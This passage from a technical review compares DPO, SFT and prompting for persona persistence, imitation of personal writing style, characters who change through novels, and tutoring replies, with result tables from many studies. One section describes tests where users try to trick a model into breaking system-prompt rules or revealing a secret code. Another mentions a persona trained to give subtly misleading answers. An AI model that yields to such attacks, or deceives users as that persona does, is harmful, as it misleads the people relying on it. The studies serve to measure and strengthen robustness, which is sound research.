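| More coherent than the DPO stage alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The DPO stage accounts for most of the persona's persistence. Random guessing among eleven personas would score about 0.09, and DPO alone reached 0.66 to 0.84. The later SFT stage added between 0.11 and 0.20, and most of the evidence for better coherence also depends on SFT. One example in the paper shows the difference between the stages. When asked for a haiku, the original Llama wrote about falling snow, and the humorous version still wrote about snowflakes after the DPO stage. After the SFT stage, its haiku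 began "My thoughts are popcorn".

Self-reflection itself may not have produced the later gains. That stage added about 8 million tokens of training to the 6 million used for DPO, and it included ten-turn conversations, whereas every DPO example was a single question and reply. More in-character conversation of any kind might have helped as much. Maiya and colleagues also didn't train a version using SFT on the teacher's replies instead of DPO, so their study doesn't show whether the rejected replies were necessary.

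The use of GLM 4.5 Air to judge coherence is also a weakness, because the same model wrote the chosen replies. A bias towards its own style could have favoured the trained models over the prompted and steered ones. This bias is less likely to explain their lead over the DPO-only versions, which had learned from the same replies. Gemma was an exception, as its trained version nearly tied with the prompted one. Maiya and colleagues noticed that Gemma exaggerated less than the other two models when prompted.

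They also ran five multiple-choice benchmarks on the three value personas and concluded that only the malicious one lost any notable ability. Its constitution calls for subtly misleading answers, and Llama's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, dropped from 67.4% to 53.9%. With the other two personas, no model's MMLU score fell by more than 3.3 points. However, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and 47.4% with the loving one, far more than the 1.2-point margin of error. Qwen also gained more than ten points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, so training affected ability unevenly.

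### Training a model to obey its system prompt

Instead of training a separate model for each of its hundreds of personas, a company could train one model to follow system prompts more strictly. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, collected 1,850 real system prompts from two public libraries of custom chatbots. One prompt creates Carlos the Duck, who may answer only in quacks and gestures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about ten user messages for each prompt. Half fit the prompt's rules and half conflict with them, for example by telling Carlos to speak English.

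Mu and colleagues included GPT-4o's answers to these messages in an SFT mixture of about 151,000 examples from eight sources. For DPO, they used about 30,000 pairs. In a third of them, GPT-4o wrote the chosen reply and Mistral 7B, a weaker model that broke the rules more often, wrote the rejected one. In another third, the rejected reply answered the same question but followed a different system prompt.

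The table shows the percentage of test cases passed by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before and after training, and by two closed OpenAI models. The first test mixes requests that fit the system prompt with requests that conflict with it. In the second, the conversation already contains many examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, which can lead the model to continue that task. In the next two, users try to trick the model into breaking rules or revealing a secret code. In the last, the system prompt contains precise formatting rules.

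| | Llama, untrained | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting and conflicting requests | 47.3 | 50.6 | 72.0 | 66.9 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| Distracting conversation | 61.9 | 29.2 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 54.6 | 81.5 |
| Attempts to break rules | 54.9 | 78.7 | 58.0 | 83.2 | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| Attacks on a secret code | 55.5 | 77.1 | 46.9 | 78.5 | 85.6 | 84.7 |
| Formatting rules | 66.2 | 64.3 | 77.0 | 83.8 | 78.1 | 93.8 |

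DPO alone was much worse than SFT followed by DPO when users attacked the system prompt. On the secret-code test, it scored lower than the untrained model. It was also about seven points behind SFT followed by DPO on formatting rules. Its small leads on the first two tests are within the margin of error.

The training data may explain this better than the method does. The SFT mixture contained about 12,500 examples of users trying to override the system prompt, while none of the three sources of DPO pairs focused on such attacks. DPO could also weaken the resistance gained from SFT. When Mu and colleagues started from the raw version of Qwen 2.5 7B, the score on the secret-code test fell from 63.9% after SFT to 54.9% after DPO.

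SFT alone cut Llama's score on distracting conversations from 61.9% to 29.2%, close to the 24.6% that the raw Llama 3 8B reached with the same SFT. It seems to have undone some of the training that Meta had given the model before release. Adding DPO raised the score to 81.0%, so the rejected replies made a large difference. This is probably the most relevant of the five tests for a persona that has to last through a long conversation.

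These tests check whether a model follows rules with a clear pass or fail, such as "answer only in quacks", so they leave out instructions like "be humorous". A model could follow every rule in a persona's prompt and still sound flat.

Among the closed models, o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored above 80% on every test without any training by the user. GPT-4o was much weaker on distracting conversations. Both models are now old. In a related study, Mu and colleagues added up to 20 simple if-then rules to the system prompt of an adventure game, and all five models they tested approached a 100% failure rate as the number of rules grew. This finding is worth checking on newer models. Real system prompts in their collection averaged about five rules, so a developer who relies on prompting has a reason to keep the persona's description short.

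### Characters who change during the story

A model playing a fictional character can get the voice right but respond in a way that doesn't fit that point in the story. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a benchmark built from 19 novels. It uses language models to trace how each character's values, motives or relationships develop, and divides each development into phases. Harry Potter, for example, moves from wanting wrongdoers punished in the first book to forgiving them in the fifth. The model answers the same question at every phase. In one question, a former bully asks Harry for help ten years later, and Harry should refuse in an early phase, hesitate in a middle one and accept in a late one.

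Song and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models on suitable replies with SFT, then used DPO on 14,671 pairs. The chosen reply fits the character's current phase, and the rejected reply fits the phase just before or after it. Both replies are in character and answer the same question, so the pair isolates the difference in phase. SFT trains only on the chosen reply, and most of the words in that reply reflect what stays constant about the character.

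The test used five novels that were not in the training data. The prompt always included a description of the character's development up to the current chapter. An LLM judge scored each reply from 1 to 100 against a reference answer for that phase. The table averages the benchmark's four scores.

| | Scenes from the novel | New scenes in its world | Scenes outside its world | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
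| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 53.0 | 48.3 | 49.1 | 50.1 |
| After SFT | 59.1 | 57.1 | 59.0 | 58.4 |
| After SFT and DPO | 55.4 | 61.9 | 63.8 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | 66.3 | 60.8 | 60.2 | 62.4 |

Across 1,750 probes, the DPO version did better than the SFT version on 940, worse on 702 and about the same on the rest. The average gain was only 1.89 points because DPO helped on scenes outside the novel's world and hurt on scenes from the novel. In scenes from the novel, the plot leaves the character less room to act differently, so the right answers for neighbouring phases are often similar. Song and colleagues found at least one hard-to-distinguish pair of neighbouring phases in 68.5% of these probes, compared with 22.8% for scenes outside the novel's world. With DPO, the model had learned to answer differently for each phase, and it apparently did so even where the answers should be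 similar. The 8B model didn't show this trade-off. Its score on scenes from the novel rose from 53.5 after SFT to 56.0 after DPO.

The gains from DPO are easiest to see in characters who change a great deal. After SFT, Don Quixote announced himself as a knight at every phase, but after DPO he stopped once he had repented, and talked about going home to his family. Voldemort was stoic throughout after SFT ("I do not falter"), but after DPO he could lose his composure.

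DPO made Qwen's portrayal of Hagrid worse by giving him a first-person inner monologue. He is a loud, expansive character whose scenes tend to involve several people talking, so the untrained Qwen's tendency to narrate scenes in the third person suited him better. In the 180 probes that Song and colleagues examined closely, Hagrid was the only character for whom the first-person style was a net loss.

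The benchmark's judge might have favoured that style simply because it uses the first person. Song and colleagues tested this by telling the original Qwen to speak as the character in the first person and present tense. On a sample of 150 probes, Qwen's score fell from 53.8 to 50.0, while the DPO model scored 56.7. The instruction often led Qwen to insert names and places from the book into scenes where they didn't belong. The DPO model's advantage over the original therefore doesn't come from the first person alone, although this check didn't include the SFT version.

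Prompting also worked, provided the prompt described how the character had changed. All six models in the main comparison did better with this description than with chapter summaries or retrieved passages. For two of the untrained models, a version about 40 times shorter, which named only each kind of change and the current phase, worked nearly as well. The description still helped after training. With only the character's name and the chapter, the 32B DPO model scored 49.9, about ten points below its score with the full description.

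DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, still scored higher overall without any of this training. Song and colleagues' 32B model overtook it after a further round of reinforcement learning that scored each new reply against the reference for its own phase. In a comparison on slightly fewer probes, this round raised the 32B model's score from 60.2 to 68.2 and recovered the loss on scenes from the novel.

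### When DPO learns from the plan instead of the reply

*Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite plain Chinese sentences in the voices of eight fictional characters. After SFT, the model sometimes planned the right style but failed to carry it out, so the study used DPO to try to correct this. It gave both outputs in each preference pair the same plan, because a model that plans before it replies can otherwise lower its DPO loss by changing only the plan.

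Removing the character's vocabulary from the prompt for the rejected examples probably changed their plans as well as their sentences. The log-probability of a whole example splits into two parts:

log p(plan and sentence) = log p(plan) + log p(sentence, given the plan)

When β is 0.1, a shift of 30 in the plans' log-probabilities gives a margin of 3, even if the model has learned nothing about the sentences. In the ordinary DPO run, the model ranked every pair correctly by step 60, and the margin grew from 0.26 to 3.26 by step 220.

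When the plans are shared, the first part cancels and the task becomes harder. In this case, the model ranked 82% to 95% of the pairs correctly during training.

In the table, meaning is the similarity between the rewritten sentence and the original, and style is its similarity to the character's usual speech. Valid style is the style score, counted as zero for any sentence whose meaning score is not above 0.75.

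| | Meaning | Style | Valid style |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.897 | 0.656 | 0.610 |
| SFT, then ordinary DPO | 0.860 | 0.731 | 0.610 |
| SFT, then DPO with shared plans | 0.878 | 0.730 | 0.632 |
| GLM-4.7, prompted | 0.614 | 0.958 | 0.194 |

Ordinary DPO raised the style score as much as the version with shared plans did, so the study's conclusion that ordinary DPO took a shortcut through the plans can't be the full explanation. Sharing the plans improved the preservation of meaning instead. The sentence follows from the plan, so a model that learns to write showier plans may also write showier sentences that keep less of the original meaning.

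The advantage of DPO with shared plans over SFT is also small and depends on the cut-off for meaning. Its lead in valid style falls from 0.064 at a cut-off of 0.60 to 0.022 at 0.75 and 0.006 at 0.80. Sharing the plans didn't prevent likelihood displacement either. The chosen examples lost probability throughout training, which the study attributes to the many words that the two sentences in each pair share.

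GLM-4.7, a far larger model prompted with two sample rewrites, had the opposite problem. In one test sentence, the speaker has no special plans for the weekend and will keep training to get stronger. When rewriting it in the voice of Zhongli, a solemn video-game character, the small DPO model kept the content and added a restrained "merely" and "nothing more". GLM-4.7 wrote about the power of rock, the study of alchemy and a contract with the character's homeland. An LLM judge nevertheless rated GLM-4.7 at 4.92 out of 5 for staying in character, and the DPO model at 3.14.

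Five human raters saw a smaller difference between GLM-4.7 and the DPO model, scoring their overall usability at 2.81 and 2.93 respectively. They rated GLM-4.7 higher for naturalness (3.02 to 2.83) but the DPO model higher for keeping the meaning (4.41 to 3.24). The raters didn't see the SFT version with plans, so their scores don't show whether DPO improved on it. GLM-4.7 strayed from the meaning partly because its prompt listed 25 of the character's typical words and told the model to use them. A prompt that offered the words only where they fit might have kept more of the meaning.

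## Imitating one person's way of writing

Fans can list a fictional character's catchphrases, but nobody has made such a list for most people's writing. Someone who wants a chatbot to draft emails in their own voice might ask for "friendly but brief". That describes thousands of people and leaves out most of what a friend would recognise in their writing.

Language models also struggle to describe a personal style. In *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026), a model read ten posts by a blogger and named five distinctive traits. It did this three times for each of ten bloggers. The lists for the same blogger overlapped by only 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so two lists of five typically shared about two traits.

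An alternative is to show the model examples of the person's writing, but examples carry topic and mood as well as style. If the samples are five emails to a landlord, they don't show whether the short sentences are a habit or a sign of irritation. The model may also copy topics from the emails, such as boiler repairs.

The same mixing makes imitation hard to test. Researchers usually have a model write about the subject of a real text that it hasn't seen, then compare the two texts. When Sawant used the first sentence of the real post as the prompt, an LLM judge said in 50% of cases that the same person could have written both texts, even though the writing model had seen nothing else by that author. With a neutral summary of the post as the prompt, the figure fell to 22%.

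### DITTO: preferring the person's text to the model's

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), a training method that needs fewer than ten examples of a person's writing, called demonstrations. It assumes that what the person wrote for a task is better than anything the model would write for it. Each demonstration can therefore serve as the chosen reply in any number of preference pairs, because the model can always generate another reply to use as the rejected one.

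The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model briefly on the demonstrations with SFT.
2. Have the current model write several replies to the prompt of each demonstration.
3. Assemble a batch of pairs. In 70% of them, a demonstration beats one of the newest replies. In 20%, a demonstration beats a reply from an earlier round. In the other 10%, a reply from a later round beats one from an earlier round.
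4. Update the model with DPO, keeping the reference model fixed, and go back to step 2.

Ten replies to each of seven demonstrations give 70 pairs per round, while SFT uses only the seven texts. The last 10% of pairs depend on the further assumption that the model improves from round to round. Shaikh and colleagues can't guarantee this, but found it usually held.

The researchers tested DITTO on 20 authors, half of them students writing emails and essays and half journalists. For each author, they trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on seven of that author's texts. GPT-4 then compared two imitations with a real text by the author and picked the closer one. In a separate study, 16 people each wrote four emails as demonstrations, then chose between drafts for new tasks without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives each method's win rate against all the others.

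| | Student emails and essays | News articles | Emails judged by the participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4, participant's own prompt | – | – | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| Mistral, few-shot | 46.9% | 40.4% | – |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% | – |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |

SPIN is an earlier self-play method, designed for thousands of demonstrations. The paper's main result is an average lead of about 19 percentage points over few-shot prompting, SFT and self-play, but the lead varied widely between these methods. Across the first two columns, it was 12 points over SFT, 18 over few-shot GPT-4, 20 over SPIN and 33 over few-shot Mistral. On the student texts, the lead over few-shot GPT-4 was not statistically significant.

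GPT-4's bias towards its own writing probably made DITTO's lead over the GPT-4 prompts look smaller than it was. The participants' judgements are better evidence, since they were judging drafts of their own emails. Many of them were PhD students used to prompting, and they could revise their prompts as they went. Their prompts still did slightly worse than giving GPT-4 the four demonstrations, though the gap was only about six comparisons out of 128.

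### Why comparisons beat imitation alone

DITTO includes SFT as its first step, so its lead over SFT shows what the added comparisons contributed. One of the three reasons Shaikh and colleagues give for the gain is the amount of data, since a model can easily overfit seven texts but DITTO can generate a nearly unlimited number of comparisons.

The second is that the rejected replies show the model what to avoid. If someone never opens an email with "I hope this message finds you well", their seven emails contain no direct evidence against the phrase, but the rejected replies do, because the model keeps using it. GPT-4 used that phrase more often than the DITTO models did.

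The third reason is that a model trained on comparisons can sometimes do better than the person it learned from. In the notation of the DPO derivation, where p is the trained model, q the reference model and t the optimal model, the average reward for a prompt x is

average reward of p = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ t) + β · KL(p ‖ q)

So p can get a higher reward than the demonstrations if it is close enough to the optimum and far enough from its starting point. Of the three reasons, this is the weakest when the goal is a personal style. The reward is unknown, so nobody can check the condition, and DITTO's derivation assumes that the demonstrations come from the writer who maximises the reward. Text that resembles a person more than their own writing does would also be a caricature.

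The results depended heavily on the details of the procedure. In a separate set of comparisons on the student texts, the full method had a win rate of 70.1%. Removing the pairs with older replies lowered it to 63.6%, and generating all the rejected replies at the start lowered it to 57.3%. The second drop is probably because the model learns almost nothing from a fixed set of pairs once it separates the preferred and rejected replies well, while fresh replies show the habits that remain. Replacing the reference model after every round, as SPIN does, gave the lowest win rate, 45.8%.

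Shaikh and colleagues also compared demonstrations with ordinary preference labels. One author wrote four demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of model outputs. DPO on pairs from the original Mistral brought no improvement, apparently because neither reply in a pair sounded like the author. When the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, 500 were still not enough to match DITTO. The test involved only one person, but the result fits Butcher's point that preference training needs a model that can already produce the wanted style. DITTO avoids this requirement by including the person's own text in the pairs.

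Training took about 15 minutes per author, compared with 2 for SFT. It could also damage other abilities. Some trained models refused to write programs, replying that they had no idea how. Switching off the LoRA matrices for programming requests solved this, but the software then has to recognise which requests call for the personal style.

### Closed models imitating everyday writers

Most people who want a chatbot to write like them will paste a few samples into a closed model. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for 400 ordinary writers of news articles, work emails, forum posts and blogs. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, received five samples of an author's writing and a summary of what to write.

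Four kinds of software then checked the imitations. An attribution model predicted who most likely wrote a text, and a verification model predicted whether the same person had written the imitation and the real text. A third tool compared features such as word categories and sentence patterns, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, checked for signs of AI writing. The table shows the attribution and detection results for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

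| | News articles | Work emails | Forum posts | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right author in top five, no samples | 87.7% | 28.9% | 19.1% | 19.6% |
| Right author in top five, five samples | 92.2% | 59.6% | 35.6% | 44.3% |
| Right author in top five, real texts | 94.9% | 79.8% | 89.7% | 95.5% |
| Classified as human, five samples | 20.5% | 54.3% | 20.8% | 18.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can partly imitate people in structured formats such as news and email but struggle with informal writing. The samples clearly helped, and brought the texts closer to the writers' own on the third measure. The news result is less impressive than it looks, because Gemini reached 87.7% without seeing any of the journalist's writing. Journalists tend to cover particular subjects, and the summary revealed the subject. The five samples added less than five points.

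The verification model has a similar weakness on emails. It accepted 96.4% of Gemini's imitations, but it also accepted 86.0% of the emails that Gemini wrote without any samples. On blogs, it accepted only 21.3% of the imitations.

GPTZero classified nearly all the real texts as human, but fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's news articles, forum posts and blogs. Wang and colleagues suspect, however, that the detector is better at detecting text from GPT models than from others.

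Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made attribution worse. On emails, the average for three models fell from 69.3% to 36.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples from one topic show too little of a person's range. GPTZero rated the result as more human when the prompt included the opening words of the real text, but a user who wants a new email doesn't have its opening yet.

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) found that newer models did little better. They gave six models three reviews by each of 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen for their unusually consistent styles, which should have made the task easier. An imitation succeeded if, according to an authorship model, it was as close to the reviewer's own texts as two reviews by the same person usually are. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.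 Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded in 1.5% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5%.

Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, at 32.5%, but it had copied from the samples. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 sentences that matched the samples exactly, while the reviewers' own texts had just 58 exact matches with each other. The other prompt included detailed style advice and a strong instruction not to copy, but Gemini still reproduced 690 sentences. The detailed advice made little difference to most models' scores and made Grok's worse.

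Sawant measured the remaining gap with LUAR, a model trained to recognise authors. Texts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, and texts by two different bloggers 0.626. Imitations by Qwen3-32B scored 0.508 with five sample posts in the prompt and 0.484 with no information about the author. The imitations were therefore less similar to the target's writing than another blogger's texts were on average. LUAR still distinguished imitations of one blogger from imitations of another, so the samples did change the writing, but it remained recognisably the model's. Part of the gap may come from the task, since the bloggers wrote freely and Qwen expanded a short summary.

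An LLM judge rated the imitations more favourably. When Qwen worked from a written profile of the author, its posts showed 54.2% of the traits on the judge's list, compared with 42.7% for the author's own posts. But a model had produced both the profile and the list by summarising the author's samples, so Qwen was following the same sort of description that the judge checked its posts against. The profile worked no better than the samples when measured by LUAR.

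### Prompting against fine-tuning in literary fiction

These failures could be due to how little text the models had to work from. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, used much richer prompts. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Each prompt had 20 excerpts from the author's work, a style description written by doctoral students in English literature, and a detailed outline of the content.

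The human competitors were 28 writers, nearly all from leading creative writing programmes, who worked from the same prompts. Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the copy to write the excerpt from the description.

The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The study reports odds ratios, which the table converts to approximate percentages. For example, an odds ratio of 8.16 corresponds to readers choosing the AI passage about 74% of the time.

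| Share choosing the AI passage | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers, prompted AI | 29% | 27% |
| General readers, prompted AI | 51% | 57% |
| Expert readers, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 74% | 58% |
| General readers, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 80% | 70% |

Experts strongly preferred the human passages to those from prompted models, while general readers saw no difference in style and slightly preferred the AI's writing. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI for both style and writing quality. Interviews and written comments in Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, help explain why the groups differed. General readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity. Experts looked at narrative voice, imagery and how characters think, where a prompted model's stock phrases are easier to notice. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 97% of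 the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

The study used SFT for fine-tuning and did not test DPO, so it provides no evidence that DPO would do better than SFT. It does show that prompting fell short of what the same closed model could do with training. If anything, it shows how well SFT can work when there is plenty of text. An author's books supply thousands of examples of how the author writes, so rejected replies, which show what the author would not write, may be less necessary.

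The comparison also favours training because the fine-tuned model had learned from complete works, whereas the prompted models and the human writers had 20 excerpts. However, fine-tuned models trained on more text did no better than those trained on less. Training a model and generating a novel's length of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, using the fine-tuning service that OpenAI is now closing.

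### Prompting with mistakes and explanations

The best reply on behalf of prompting borrows DITTO's idea. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, put the comparisons into the prompt instead of the training data. (Cho also led the study of radio-style prompts for spoken replies.)

The method, TICL, starts from a few-shot prompt. The model attempts a task for which the person's real text is available, using the person's other texts as examples. It then compares its attempt with the real text and explains how the styles differ. Unless the model rates the attempt as good enough, the attempt and the explanation go into the prompt, labelled as a mistake to avoid. After several passes through the examples, TICL keeps the version of the prompt that works best on held-out texts.

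Cho and colleagues used the same two collections of writing as DITTO. GPT-4o judged which of two texts was closer in style to five real samples. The table shows win rates against DITTO on Mistral 7B and against the author's real text, with the student texts first and the news articles second.

| | Against DITTO | Against the real author |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 42.5% / 76.5% | 21.0% / 25.5% |
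| GPT-4o, TICL | 53.0% / 82.5% | 31.0% / 28.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, few-shot | 74.0% / 86.5% | 43.5% / 53.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TICL | 79.5% / 91.5% | 54.5% / 57.0% |
| Mistral 7B, DITTO | – | 25.0% / 10.0% |

TICL beat DITTO in every comparison, though only narrowly with GPT-4o on the student texts. But Claude with an ordinary few-shot prompt had already beaten DITTO easily, so most of Claude's advantage came from the model rather than from TICL. Nobody in either study used DITTO to train a model as strong as Claude. On Mistral 7B itself, few-shot prompting had lost to DITTO by a wide margin, and TICL worked poorly too. Mistral and GPT-4o mini kept imitating the style of the attempts the prompt labelled as bad. In practice, the choice is therefore often between prompting a strong closed model and training a small open one, and these results favour prompting the strong model.

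Most of the gain over few-shot prompting came from the explanations. Without them, Claude's win rate against the real student texts fell from 54.5% to 46.0%, close to the few-shot result. A finished prompt also didn't transfer between models. GPT-4o scored 31.0% with its own prompt and 18.3% with Claude's, presumably because a list of Claude's mistakes does little for a model that makes different ones. DITTO samples its rejected replies from the model in training for the same reason.

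The win rates above 50% against the real author call for caution. A perfect imitation should score about 50%, because the judge could not tell it from the author's own writing. A higher score suggests that Claude exaggerated the features the judge relies on, much as Qwen showed more of the listed traits than the bloggers did. Cho and colleagues also chose the authors their judge could identify most reliably. They suspect that Claude was trained on some of the news articles, which makes the student texts the safer comparison.

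TICL adds a different kind of information to the prompt, which may be why it helped where extra samples didn't. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tried up to 20 excerpts per author with two 8-billion-parameter models and found that performance peaked at five. They suggest that further excerpts may add little about the style and may make the prompt too long for the model to use well. The tasks were short, such as writing headlines and paraphrasing tweets, and the scores counted words shared with the author's own version, a rough measure of style. Still, Wang and colleagues saw little change between two and ten samples with larger models, and Shaikh and colleagues got no improvement from varying the number of samples in their few-shot prompts.

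Training on a handful of texts also has diminishing returns. DITTO's win rate rose by about 12% in relative terms from one demonstration to three, but only by about another 3% from three to seven.

### From essays and emails to conversation

None of these studies tested conversation. They cover essays, emails, news, reviews, blog and forum posts, and fiction, nearly always as a single text written for one prompt. The emails are the closest to chat, since they address someone and are fairly short, and DITTO's best evidence from human evaluation comes from them. The literary results are the least like chat, because readers of a 450-word passage have time to notice a cliché and few people have written enough books to train on.

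The difficulty of prompting for informal writing probably carries over to chat. Forum posts and blogs were the hardest for prompted models to imitate, and they resemble chat more than news does. Detectors also easily recognised the messages that prompted models wrote when simulating users, which is consistent with this.

A person's style is harder to recognise in short messages. In Sawant's tests of real blog posts, LUAR gave two texts by the same author a higher similarity than two by different authors 76% of the time when it compared single posts, and 96% when it compared groups of five. A chat reply of one or two lines contains even less evidence of style than a post. A rough imitation may therefore be convincing for a few turns, and a person's habits, such as how quickly they answer a question or how often they ask one, may become noticeable only over a whole conversation. A model can't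 learn these habits from isolated emails.

A chatbot also has to answer questions on subjects the person never wrote about. Some DITTO models replied that they did not know how to write code, which would be a minor nuisance in an email assistant but a serious fault in a general chatbot.

DITTO could be adapted to dialogue fairly easily. Shaikh and colleagues suggest taking demonstrations from people's edits to a model's output, and a user who rewrites a chatbot's reply mid-conversation provides one. The rejected replies would then have to answer the same conversation up to that point, so that each pair differs only in the reply.

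## Asking and hinting instead of answering

A child asks a chatbot why the sky is blue. It could explain that air scatters blue light more than red. It could also ask what colour the sky turns at sunset, and why that might happen. Both replies can have the same friendly tone and plain wording, but they make different conversational moves: one answers and the other hints. A vague request leaves an assistant with a similar choice, between guessing what the user means and asking. (Counsellors choose between moves too, for example when they reflect a client's words back instead of giving advice.)

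Ordinary training pushes a chatbot towards answering rather than asking. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training on single turns and rewards for direct answers, which penalise a model for asking first. Suppose a user asks for a laptop recommendation, and a rater compares a list of laptops with a question about the budget. The list looks more helpful because the rater never sees the better list that the question would have led to. DPO usually starts from an assistant that already tends to answer, so it has to counteract that tendency.

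### Preference pairs for tutors

*Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models* (Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of SFT and preference training for tutors. GPT-4 wrote conversations about college biology in which a tutor splits each problem into smaller ones. Before each tutor reply, GPT-4 also filled in fields for an assessment of the student's last answer, the action to take (such as giving a hint), and the stage reached in the problem.

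Sonkar and colleagues first trained three small open models on 600 of these conversations with SFT. They then compared each model's output with GPT-4's on another 600. If any of the three fields differed, they used GPT-4's version as the chosen reply and the model's own as the rejected one. They continued training with DPO or one of two related methods, IPO and KTO. IPO trains towards a fixed margin between the two replies instead of an ever larger one, and KTO uses single replies labelled good or bad. The table shows how often the models' fields matched GPT-4's in new conversations.

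| | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then IPO | SFT, then KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 74% | 71% | 72% |
| Zephyr 7B | 23% | 73% | 72% | 75% |

The comparison isn't even, because the preference-trained models had learned from twice as many conversations. Running SFT on all 1,200 conversations would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra data. The scores also measure only whether a model picks the same labels as GPT-4, so a tutor that correctly chooses "give a hint" could score well even if the hint it writes is useless.

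A second test measured the perplexity of the replies themselves, which is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability. At points where the tutor should give a hint, the hint and the full solution had nearly the same perplexity under the original Llama (2.02 and 2.04). After SFT, perplexity was 1.77 for the hint and 2.44 for the solution, and after DPO it was 1.70 and 2.45. SFT had already produced nearly all of the change for Llama, although Sonkar and colleagues describe it as a partial fix that preference training improves dramatically.

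The better argument for preference training comes from long lessons, where Llama's accuracy after SFT fell from 75% in the first round to 60% by the eighth, while the preference-trained versions stayed at around 75%.

Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, built pairs of tutor replies that isolate particular faults. They treated language models' wrong solutions to mathematics problems as students' work, and GPT-5 wrote a good tutor reply to each. GPT-4.1 then made five worse versions of each reply, changing as little as possible. One added a factual error, one missed the student's mistake, one gave advice that was too general, one revealed the final answer, and one was less clear. Pairing the good replies with their worse versions gave 29,390 pairs.

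In one example, a student makes an algebra error and concludes that a petrol tank holds 64 gallons instead of 32. The chosen reply asks what equation the student has after adding 12 to both sides. One rejected reply says, "Nice work! That's a clever approach." Another works out the answer. A third, meant to be unclear, asks nearly the same questions as the chosen reply. This happened often, so such pairs counted half as much in the DPO loss.

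Petukhova and her co-authors trained their main model, Qwen3-8B, with SFT on about 200,000 tutor turns and then with DPO. In the best version, the prompt included the correct solution and whether the student was right. The model still often copied numbers wrongly, so they added 20,000 pairs in which the rejected reply had altered numbers. GPT-5 checked 1,000 replies from each model for factual errors, then rated the error-free ones.

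| | SFT | SFT, then DPO | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No factual errors | 59.7% | 70.1% | 96.2% |
| Identifies the mistake | 42.6% | 57.1% | 94.0% |
| Shows where the mistake is | 29.0% | 45.1% | 81.4% |
| Gives the student a clear next step | 57.9% | 61.5% | 76.2% |

Without the 20,000 extra pairs, DPO reached only 60.1% on the first row, so the gain in accuracy came from those pairs, which targeted a known fault. GPT-5 also rated its own replies generously. A small model trained to rate tutors found a clear next step in only 20.5% of them, since a student has little left to do once the tutor has given the answer.

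Ten human annotators then compared replies to 35 conversations. They preferred the SFT model to the original in 67.6% of cases, but preferred the DPO model to the SFT model in only 35.3%. The second result is weak support for the DPO stage, though it doesn't mean that annotators preferred the SFT model, because they could also call two replies equal. They preferred the DPO model to GPT-5 in 54.3% of cases, most often because GPT-5 had revealed the answer or given the student less help in reasoning.

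A better prompt might have reversed that last result. GPT-5 wrote the chosen training replies using a long prompt that included an instruction not to give the answer away. The tutors' shorter template includes an instruction to guide the student towards the correct reasoning, but none against stating the answer.

DPO also made tutors worse at responding to students who were right. Petukhova and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-nano through OpenAI's service. When the student's solution was correct, the model's share of replies without factual errors fell from 92.5% after SFT to 63.2% after DPO. In one example, a student correctly added up the money from a cake sale. The SFT version replied "Well done" and offered a summary, while the DPO version asked whether 23 slices of cheesecake meant 23 × $4 or 4 × 23, which are equal.

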